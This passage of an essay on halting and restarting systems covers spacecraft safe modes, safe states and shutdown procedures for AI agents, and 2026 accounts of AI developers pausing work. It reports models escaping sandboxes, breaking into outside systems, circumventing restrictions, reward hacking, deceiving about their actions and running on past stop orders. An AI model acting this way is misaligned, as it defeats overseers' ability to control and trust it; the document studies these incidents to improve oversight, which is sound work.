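| 2.6 days | 6 days | 125 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 301 days |

If the hold is safe, a team loses far less science by waiting much too long than by restarting much too soon. A team that waits a week instead of 2.6 days loses about eight extra days of science on average, while one that waits two hours loses about 163. If the hold is dangerous, a long wait is the worst choice in the table. A team therefore needs to find out first how safe the hold is, which SOHO's operators never did.

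The restart risk falls when people learn or repair something. Waiting alone lowers it only when the cause goes away by itself, as a solar storm does. Otherwise, if a team waits two days without checking anything, p stays the same and p′ is zero. For SOHO, looking at gyro A would have taken a few minutes and accounted for most of the fall in p, so the rule might have allowed a restart well within 48 hours.

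The rule also covers only the next moment, so it can mislead when information arrives all at once. Suppose a test will finish tomorrow and cut the restart risk from 20% to 1%, but nothing will change before then. Because p′ is zero now, a team that followed the rule literally would restart today. The team should instead compare the full outcomes of restarting today and waiting for the test. With L = 1,000 days, waiting prevents an expected loss of 190 days, in exchange for one day's downtime plus a day's risk in the hold.

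Nobody knows p exactly, and people who want the system running again may guess too low. SOHO's operators wanted to return to their timetable, and AI developers can be under commercial pressure to end a hold. It is sensible to have someone who isn't responsible for the schedule estimate the risk, or at least to write down the estimate and the reasons for it before the restart. An operator who had to write down why they thought gyro B was faulty might have asked what else could explain the disagreement.

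### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

Some deadlines can't move. NASA's New Horizons had been flying towards Pluto for nine and a half years when it went into safe mode on 4 July 2015. It was due to pass Pluto on 14 July, too fast to stop or turn back. Missing the flyby would have defeated most of the mission's purpose.

Controllers lost contact with the spacecraft for 81 minutes, until its backup computer restored contact. The main computer had been overloaded by compressing pictures while copying the flyby commands into permanent memory. The investigation attributed the problem to the timing of the commands and found no fault in the hardware or software. The team had no plans to repeat that combination of jobs before the flyby.

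A quick restart was reasonable because the team had found the cause and had good reason to think the same problem would not happen again at Pluto. New Horizons resumed science on 7 July, in time to begin its main sequence of flyby commands. A command and its reply took about nine hours, so the team had time for at most about eight exchanges in the three days before the restart. The team gave up 30 of the 496 observations planned for 4 to 16 July, or about 6%, but kept the critical ones.

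In the waiting rule, c is the loss from each day of waiting. It was small at first, because rushing on the first evening would have saved only some distant pictures of Pluto. It would have become very large around 14 July, because waiting ten days would have meant missing the flyby. The team used the time it had before that deadline to investigate.

SOHO's team, by contrast, had combined the gyro and wheel work partly because of a scheduling problem with the antennas it shared with other missions. If the work had slipped by two days, scientists would have lost some observations and somebody would have had to rearrange the antenna bookings. A good way to tell the two kinds of deadline apart is to ask exactly what will happen if the deadline passes.

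### The rescue of Swift

In 2026 a spacecraft called LINK was sent to rescue NASA's Swift telescope, which had been observing gamma-ray bursts since 2004 and was losing altitude. Swift had no thrusters to raise its orbit, and unusually strong solar activity had increased the drag on it from the upper atmosphere. NASA expected it to drop below about 300 kilometres in autumn 2026, after which it would fall quickly and be much harder to rescue.

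In September 2025 NASA gave Katalyst Space a $30 million contract to build LINK, which would grip Swift and push it back up to 600 kilometres. NASA reports that the predicted date of that point of no return determined every decision about how much risk to accept. In an interview for Central Florida Public Media's *Rescuing a rescue mission* (2026), the space reporter Stephen Clark said there was very little to lose, because Swift would burn up without the mission. In the waiting rule, L includes only what a failed attempt would take away, which was small in this case.

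Swift's operators also postponed the deadline by reducing the telescope's drag. From December 2025 they replaced about a quarter of its targets with low-drag pointing directions, and from February they pointed it only in those directions. NASA predicted that this would keep Swift above 300 kilometres until October. This meant about six months without planned observations, but it gave LINK time to launch.

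LINK launched on 3 July. About a week later, a power switch for one of its three reaction wheels failed, according to Kieran Wilson, who led the project at Katalyst. *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that Wilson's team worked around the fault by changing LINK's software and how they operated it, then carried on. Late in July, a thruster valve stopped responding, which sent LINK into a spin, and another power switch failed afterwards. ABC News' *Mission to rescue space telescope may be in jeopardy* (2026) adds that the power trouble left LINK with only one working wheel, and that it had also lost some use of the cold gas thrusters it needed for fine movements near Swift.

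Perhaps the first switch failure should have led to a longer pause. But time was short, and it isn't clear that a pause would have prevented the spin, which began with a valve. Two power switch failures within a few weeks do suggest a common cause, and a team without a deadline would have had good reason to look for one before going on.

Katalyst used LINK's weak electric engines to slow the spin from nine degrees a second to 1.47 by 5 August. NASA then announced that LINK would stay at that rate while the team prepared new control software. The team sent the software on 11 August but gave up trying to lift Swift on 19 August, according to *No-Go for Katalyst’s Reboost of NASA’s Swift Observatory* (2026).

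Reports give different reasons for LINK's failure to rescue Swift. Smith quotes Wilson, who mainly blamed the loss of the reaction wheels. ETV Bharat's *Private Spacecraft Falls Back To Earth After Failing To Rescue Ageing NASA Telescope* (2026) says that engineers had regained control but LINK no longer had enough fuel. Both may be right, because the engines that slowed LINK's spin during the recovery used propellant it needed to lift Swift.

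A failed attempt to grip Swift could have ended its observations about eight weeks earlier than they actually ended. If success would have given Swift another five years, even a 3% chance of success would have made the attempt worthwhile. NASA and Katalyst may have had other reasons for caution, but they probably decided against trying because LINK could no longer do the job.

Once there was no rescue to wait for, there was no reason to keep conserving Swift's altitude. The telescope resumed observations in late August, although this made it sink faster. LINK came within 12 to 15 kilometres of Swift, tested its robot arms, and re-entered the atmosphere on 25 September. Swift made its last observation on 20 October and fell over northern Sumatra on 4 November (*NASA's Swift space telescope crashes back to Earth after failed rescue attempt*, 2026).

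### Restoring service first

People who run large websites might object to this waiting. When a site goes down, its engineers usually try to restore service first and find the cause later. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives this advice, and compares the engineers to a pilot, whose first job in an emergency is to keep the aircraft flying. If a shop's website fails ten minutes after an update, the engineers put the old version back and study the faulty one once customers can buy things again.

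The waiting rule also favors an early restart in this case. Suppose a failed restart loses five minutes of service (L = 5), because the engineers can try again, and each minute of downtime loses one (c = 1). Waiting is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a failed restart by more than 20 percentage points every minute, which few investigations do. Spacecraft operators reach a different answer because their L is much larger.

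Restoring service before investigating makes sense if people can reverse the change and it doesn't destroy the evidence. But a restart can erase the only record of what went wrong. If 20 servers share the work and all have the fault, engineers can disconnect one, leave it untouched for study, and restart the other 19. If there is only one server, they can copy its memory and logs before the restart. Copying may take a few minutes but could prevent a second failure.

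Reversing a software change doesn't always reverse its effects. In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had very old code, which began sending huge numbers of unwanted orders to the stock market when the new system went live on 1 August. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then ran the old code too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Reinstalling the software would not have undone the trades. It would have been safer to disconnect all eight servers from the market until staff knew which code was causing the trouble.

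Spacecraft teams also restore some functions before they know the cause of a failure. NASA reported on 28 July that Katalyst planned to stop LINK's spin before investigating further, because a spinning spacecraft could not communicate reliably. Stopping the spin was a way of reaching a safe state. Katalyst and NASA left the decision about capturing Swift until they knew what LINK could still do. SOHO's operators could have waited too after the first stop. The spacecraft was facing the Sun and sending data, so they had time to find out why it had stopped before they tried to make it do anything else.

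## What a safe state for an AI system consists of

SOHO's operators knew they wanted to protect one spacecraft and keep it pointing at the Sun, but people who halt an AI system first have to decide which part of it to stop. Suppose a shop handles refunds with an AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions. The shop can close the program or cancel its access to the shop's bank account, or the company that supplies the model can switch the model off. Each option leaves different parts of the system in place.

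### Five things people can stop

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A service runs the finished model for customers, and an agent uses the model to act through tools such as email or a database.

| What people stop | What remains afterwards | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|
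| One running agent | Programs it started, work it gave to other agents, scheduled tasks, saved notes | The team that runs the agent |
| Its tools and credentials (passwords and access keys) | Changes it has already made, and any copies of its keys | The owners of the accounts and databases it used |
| A deployed service | Customers' unfinished work, and copies of the model that other people run | The provider, and customers who need a substitute |
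| A training run | The last checkpoint, the logs, and any test environments still running | The training team |
| Use of the stored weights | The files and every copy of them | Whoever controls the storage |

Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, uses a similar list in a workshop abstract published by the US standards institute NIST (2026). He says each phase of incident response needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline, a running service or an agent.

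Some companies now sell stop switches that work at several of these levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

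A narrow stop interrupts less work, but the operator has to know where the fault is. If 50 agents share a bad instruction, stopping one leaves 49 running. An operator who can't separate the affected part has to stop everything. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic did this in June 2026, when a US order barred foreign nationals from two of its models and it could not sort its users by nationality.

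### Halting an agent in order

Before stopping an agent, operators should check what depends on it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would start that task, so somebody has to disable it first. If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

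The operator then blocks new actions. The block should sit between the agent and its tools, because some agents keep working after being told to stop. Stop orders also need protection against forgery, since an intruder could plant a false one in something the agent reads. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how agents respond to stop requests, adds a signature to each request so that the agent can check who sent it.

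The system also has to either finish or stop the action already under way. A database write that takes a few milliseconds can finish, but a large upload can usually stop part-way. The choice matters most when an action can't be undone. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The flight booking is refundable and the hotel charges a cancellation fee, but nobody can recall the email. If the agent is stopped before it sends the email, the email should stay unsent.

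Sometimes nobody knows whether a stopped agent's last action happened. For example, the agent may have sent a payment request and stopped before the bank replied. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that records each action as pending before it starts and as completed afterwards. After a halt, people can look for entries still marked pending and check those with the bank.

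Once the current action is settled, the operator revokes the agent's credentials. Some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after someone closes the account that issued them, so the systems that accept them may need to block them too. The people who repair the agent's work will need their own access, which they should set up beforehand.

When an AI system stops partway through a task, the partial work has to be undone or completed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over long periods, found some way of rolling back in only 27 of 435 works. That count covers restoring the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three.

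Outside effects usually call for a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. RAC looks up a compensating action for each entry in its log, and if it can't find one, it treats the original action as having no lasting effect. This works for a tool that only reads the weather forecast, but it is risky for one that sends emails, because a sent email has lasting effects and can't be undone.

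In a simple sequence, the team would save the logs and the agent's state next, but it should copy both before it undoes anything. The saved state may also cause further trouble. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six advanced models with and without notes from earlier sessions. When users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. A team should therefore keep the notes for its investigation but review them before an agent loads them again, much as NASA's rules require a spacecraft to rely on less saved data after a failed restart.

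The team also isolates the agent's sandbox, the closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach, so that any program the team missed can't send anything out. The team then tells the people and systems that rely on the agent that it has stopped. Otherwise another program may keep repeating a request, or a clerk may assume that no warning means approval.

Lu recommends that an independent checker then look for running programs, waiting tasks and access that still works. Checking for these is much easier than supervising the agent's decisions, because the checker doesn't need to understand what the agent was trying to do. In an emergency, the team should stop the agent first and check afterwards. The check depends on good records of what the agent started. If those are incomplete, the team may have to stop unrelated work as well.

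### Moving customer records, stopped at 40%

Suppose a company tells an agent to move 500,000 customer records to a new database. The agent copies each record and then deletes it from the old database. After two hours, with 200,000 records moved, an employee notices that some addresses have lost their flat numbers and stops the agent.

The company can start by counting the records in both databases. If the old one has 300,001 and the new one 200,000, the extra record is probably one that the agent had copied but not yet deleted from the old database. A total below 500,000 would suggest that some records were missing from both.

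Customers can still use the website, which searches both databases, and they update their details about 600 times an hour. But the billing program reads only the old database, so it will miss 200,000 customers when it runs at midnight. The company has three choices.

| Choice at 14:00 | What happens to customers' changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both databases in use | The website saves 6,000 more by midnight | Restoring the noon backup at midnight would erase 7,200 changes, up from 1,200 |
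| Restore the noon backup at once | The 1,200 made since noon disappear, unless a log can restore them | It also erases the evidence, unless somebody copies it first |
| Make both databases read-only | About 6,000 wait in a queue until midnight | Urgent changes wait too, such as a new delivery address for medicine |

The company could also roll back by copying the 200,000 records from the new database to the old one. That would take about two hours at the agent's pace and keep the customers' changes, but it would keep the damaged addresses as well.

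Making the databases read-only is the best first step here, because the company doesn't yet know how many records the agent has damaged and can quickly unlock the databases later. But the company can't leave this state unattended, because somebody has to postpone the billing run and handle urgent requests, and the queue keeps growing.

If the agent had stopped because of a network fault and all 200,000 moved records were correct, finishing the job might be better than going back. A checked program could move the remaining records in three hours. The company would need to choose the restart point carefully, because the agent might have stopped after moving a customer's record but before moving that customer's orders. *DART* (2026) distinguishes between checkpoints where the software can technically continue and checkpoints where continuing makes sense.

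None of the three choices deals with effects outside the databases. If the agent had also emailed each customer to say that their account had moved, restoring the backup would make those 200,000 emails wrong, and the company would have to send a correction.

A safer job would copy all the records, check them, switch the website and the billing program to the new database, and delete the old one only at the end. A stop at 40% would then leave the old database complete and in use. Somebody could delete the partial copy or leave it for weeks.

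*Cordon* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents in general. It keeps their changes separate until the task succeeds and discards them if the task fails. In its recovery tests, rollback took only 2.9% of the measured time, and most of the rest went on executing the failed step and checking that the resumed task could continue. However, Cordon requires extra preparation before anything has gone wrong. Atomix lets tools run but makes their effects permanent only when it determines that this is safe, so it would hold back the confirmation email until then.

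The delay before a stop also matters. According to Axios, OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This makes stopping the default when responders are unsure, but the agent in this example would move another 50,000 records in that half hour.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

Leaving the databases alone would have caused harm at midnight without anyone taking another action. AI researchers met this problem when they tried to teach agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that receive a reward for their task minus a penalty:

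total reward = r − βd.

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much d counts. The baseline is difficult to choose. If it is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes other people want. In one simulated restaurant, an agent took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

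An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the dish anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But when the task is to prevent something, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, the agent then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in the baseline.

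To remove that incentive, the researchers compared each action with doing nothing for just that one step. They pointed out that this baseline can fail too. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash, so a penalty measured against the crash would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) added an example that is closer to a halt. An agent opens a door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the step-by-step baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The agent does have a reason if the result is compared with a world where it had done nothing from the beginning, because the vase would be intact in that world.

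The choice of baseline also affects how people judge a halt. Leaving the customer records split between two databases changes nothing compared with the state at 14:00, but 200,000 customers are missing from the billing run who would have been in it if the agent had never run that day. The second comparison is more useful to an operator because the agent created the split.

The 2020 paper says that its baseline represents what happens by default and is not meant to be a safe course of action. The method doesn't penalize the agent for outcomes it didn't cause. That is reasonable for training an agent not to interfere with other people, but an operator planning a halt has to consider harm from any cause.

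Later work has kept the distinction and looked for better defaults. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which measures whether models favour inaction, separates an agent's inaction from the outcome. In its example, a friend will put down an injured deer unless somebody intervenes, so the deer dies if the agent does nothing. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) replaces inaction as the default with the action that serves the same intention but commits the agent to the least in the outside world. For an agent about to send an email, that might be saving a draft. The operator has to fix this default in advance and can't switch afterwards to one that makes the agent look better.

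Another possible baseline is handing every decision to a person, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). For a halted agent, the baseline would be the state in which a human employee would have left the work.

Methods for measuring an agent's impact have spread less widely than the idea behind them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that they work mainly in small simulated worlds because they require the software to observe the whole state of the world. That is impossible for an agent on the open internet, so operators still have to list the likely effects of a halt themselves.

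### The case for a passive safe state

A file of weights does nothing until a computer loads and runs it. It can be stored for years because it doesn't need cooling, as a reactor's fuel does, or drift, as a satellite does. A paused training run can also be left for a long time. If the team saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour's work, and the team can resume from the last checkpoint a week or a year later.

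Of the three questions about what must keep running during a hold, only the one about exploitation raises a concern for stored weights. Disks fail, so the owner needs spare copies, but losing the weights would mainly harm the owner. In this case, protecting the equipment conflicts slightly with protecting everyone else, because each spare copy could be stolen.

The argument is sound for the weights themselves. It is weaker for a system that was doing something when it stopped.

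### The case for active maintenance

The clearest problem is that an AI system's earlier actions can keep having effects after it stops. Scheduled payments still go out, and other agents continue with work it gave them. Maintaining a safe state includes managing these effects, but this can end once people have cancelled the payments, dealt with the delegated work and checked the result.

Other copies of the model are harder to stop. A provider that runs every copy itself can stop them all, although a large service may run on thousands of computers with no single off switch. If the developer has published the weights, it can hold only its own copies in a safe state, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep running the model.

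This kind of stop would be more passive with AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence, which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024. The authority would stop the chips by letting the licence run out, which makes the design fail-safe, like the gas hob. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. If the licensing system itself broke down, chips that a hospital was relying on would stop too.

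Weights need guarding for as long as they exist, since a thief could run a stolen copy elsewhere. The owner already had to guard them before the halt, so the halt adds little work. Moving the weights to an encrypted disk with no network connection makes them easier to guard. An hour without a guard is also less dangerous than an hour without cooling in a reactor, because it leads to harm only if someone steals the weights in that time. Deleting every copy would end the need for a guard, but it would also destroy evidence and rule out a restart.

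A sandbox needs continuous attention only while something is running inside it. Once the team has stopped every program in the sandbox and an independent check has confirmed this, the sandbox has nothing left to contain. Lu describes situations in which evaluators may want to let an agent continue after it escapes an inner sandbox, to see what it does next. They can do this only while an outer barrier holds and they can monitor the agent properly. The agent has to stop if its activity could affect real systems or people.

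Finally, people may depend on the service. Users of a recipe app can easily manage without it, but some services are harder to replace. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to pick out the urgent scans from the 200 it receives each day, and its doctors are two days behind on reading them. Without the system, they would read the scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed on the brain might wait two days. Somebody has to sort the scans by hand for as long as the hold lasts. The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for planning that keeps the effects on critical services small when AI systems fail.

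A halted AI system usually begins in a safe state that people must actively maintain, and much of it can become passive as they finish each remaining job. In this way it resembles an aircraft that lands and parks more than a spacecraft in safe mode. People will still need to guard the weights and may have to run a replacement service until the restart. Treating the system as passive is dangerous while payments are still going out.

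### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible for oversight must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (point 4(e)). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output (point 4(d)). Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

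For an AI system that controls a machine, engineers can define a safe state in terms of the machine's surroundings. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, do this for automatic emergency braking. They ask engineers to show that a car that starts within a set of situations known to be safe stays within that set during emergency braking, as with a backup controller. The car should end up in a safe, controllable situation where the driver can take over.

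That method is harder to apply to software that screens job applications, which the Act also treats as high-risk, because stopping the software has no equivalent to parking a vehicle. If someone stops it after 400 of 1,000 applications, a sensible safe state might be that no rejections go out, the employer extends the deadline, and a person reviews the 400 decisions.

Perez writes that laws seldom define "what counts as a safe state". He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

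He also examined 1,213 incidents of harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Among the incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but missing, most lacked the technical capacity for one rather than the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a legal power to stop an agent won't help much if nobody has built the means to do it.

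The ISO standard *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers how people observe a system's state, how the system changes state, and what transferring control requires. These matter in a halt because an operator can't put a system into a safe state without knowing its current state.

Security guidance is more specific to agents. On 1 May 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, one of those agencies, has its own list of safeguards, including comprehensive logs, human approval for high-impact actions and isolation of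 agents. The directorate also advises organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence grows. That would be a good rule for restarts too. The agent would ask permission for each change at first, then gradually regain its autonomy.

Lu adds that a restart needs a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the agent will use again. Neither is possible unless somebody has recorded what the halt was supposed to achieve. Until laws and standards say more, organisations can write their own definition for each system before they start it. For the agent that moves customer records, it might read:

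- **Stopped:** no program or scheduled task started by the agent is running, and none of its credentials work.
- **Held:** both databases are read-only, the billing run is off, and copies of the data and logs are in separate storage.
- **Maintained:** a named employee checks the queue of customer requests every hour and handles urgent ones by hand.
- **Time limit:** the database manager reviews the hold by midnight and either extends it or approves a plan to finish or reverse the move.

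## How AI developers halted and restarted systems in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both halted parts of their own work, such as one training run or one kind of test, while their public services kept running. Most of what outsiders know about these halts comes from the two companies, which decided for themselves when to stop, when to restart and how much to publish.

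### OpenAI withdraws a model from its own staff

In one case, OpenAI paused access to a model that only its staff could use. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it did so because the model sometimes got around its restrictions to finish a task. The model could work by itself for very long periods, and in about May OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture.

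Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. It did no harm because it timed out, which might not happen again.

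A replay is a sensible test because it uses real failures. But OpenAI points out that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour. Old failures also may not resemble new ones. As of 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. Its post doesn't give the pause's start date or length.

### The summer pause

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the incident and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). The prototype is now close to a passive safe state, since its weights only need guarding.

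The rest of OpenAI's research was harder to stop cleanly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

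By 18 August, smaller training runs had resumed, but many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved its research on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) first. This was a good choice because that research could supply evidence for later restarts. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

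OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, says the company restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI separately delayed Astra, its next model. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

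On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and published evidence for releasing it with restrictions. In tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the July incident and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

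A score of zero is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. A model that misbehaves in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of behaving well in 100 tests in a row, and models in training or public use attempt far more than 100 tasks.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a gap in its restrictions and queried a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) says monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the model ran for another two and a half hours. If this alert had top priority, the model ran about two hours past OpenAI's 30-minute limit for pausing suspicious activity.

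OpenAI paused training and tool-using work on its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. In August, OpenAI had said it was still introducing new network controls designed to prevent a single compromise from opening a path to the internet. Either those controls did not yet cover this environment, or they did not work as intended. OpenAI had also attacked its own environments during the August pause to look for weaknesses, so the September gap shows that such tests can miss some.

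This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services and used them to get out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It restarted RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

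OpenAI said the tests had revealed no way of getting online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. There could still be a route that is hard to exploit, or one that the monitors would detect. A detectable route is tolerable only if the shutdown works. In September the monitors detected the model quickly, but stopping it took hours.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

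In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not part of the training pause. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

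OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further. On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. An unreleased product is relatively easy to stop because no customers depend on it yet, and OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had interrupted its training twice before the summer. In February it found that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, and changed the training tasks.

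In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Each environment contains tasks for the model and a way of scoring them. The company had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in over 10% of those in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after fixing them. Each had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run.

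Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and set exit criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job. The criteria, which the company did not publish, resemble written restart criteria. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic later admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside organisations.

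On 30 July the developer disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during an outside organisation's evaluations. It paused external tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused internal ones. It then searched records of recent internal evaluations. Where its own sandbox tools were in use, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

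Before restarting its internal tests, Anthropic moved the riskiest ones to stronger sandboxes. It also added a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators now have to check the sandbox before every evaluation and monitor each test as it runs. Before a series of tests, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the tasks are solvable, since an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it.

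By 31 August both kinds of evaluation had resumed. Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most RL was running again, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated version of the program that detects escapes.

A review helps only if people act on what it finds. Anthropic says its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, much as SOHO's operators dismissed the gyroscope that was working. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

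### What the companies published before restarting

| Halt | Restart condition published beforehand | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | None known | Results of the replay test, after the restart |
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | None known | New isolation and monitoring rules, after the restart |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | More evidence about alignment and safeguards | A statement that new requirements were in place, after the restart |
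| Astra's release | Adequate safeguards against severe harm | Test results, two days before release |
| OpenAI's September pause | General guidelines for safety documentation | Findings of the escape tests, three weeks after the restart |
| Anthropic's external evaluations | None known | New rules for evaluators, after the restart |
| Anthropic's remaining RL environments | Manual review or an updated detector | None by 31 August |

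The condition for OpenAI's largest run did not specify what result would have kept the run on hold. Astra's condition came from an existing policy, but OpenAI still had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that earlier company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if protections were insufficient. But several of the 2026 halts involved models that customers could not use. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models OpenAI has released but only some of its internal ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August.

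It is also hard to tell who approved each restart. OpenAI, in its posts from July to early September, and Anthropic, in its post of 31 August, wrote "we concluded" or "we restarted" without naming a responsible person or committee. A written restart criterion should specify beforehand who approves a restart.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Three days before its October restart, OpenAI proposed a more formal process. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before the company continues any RL run on its most advanced models.

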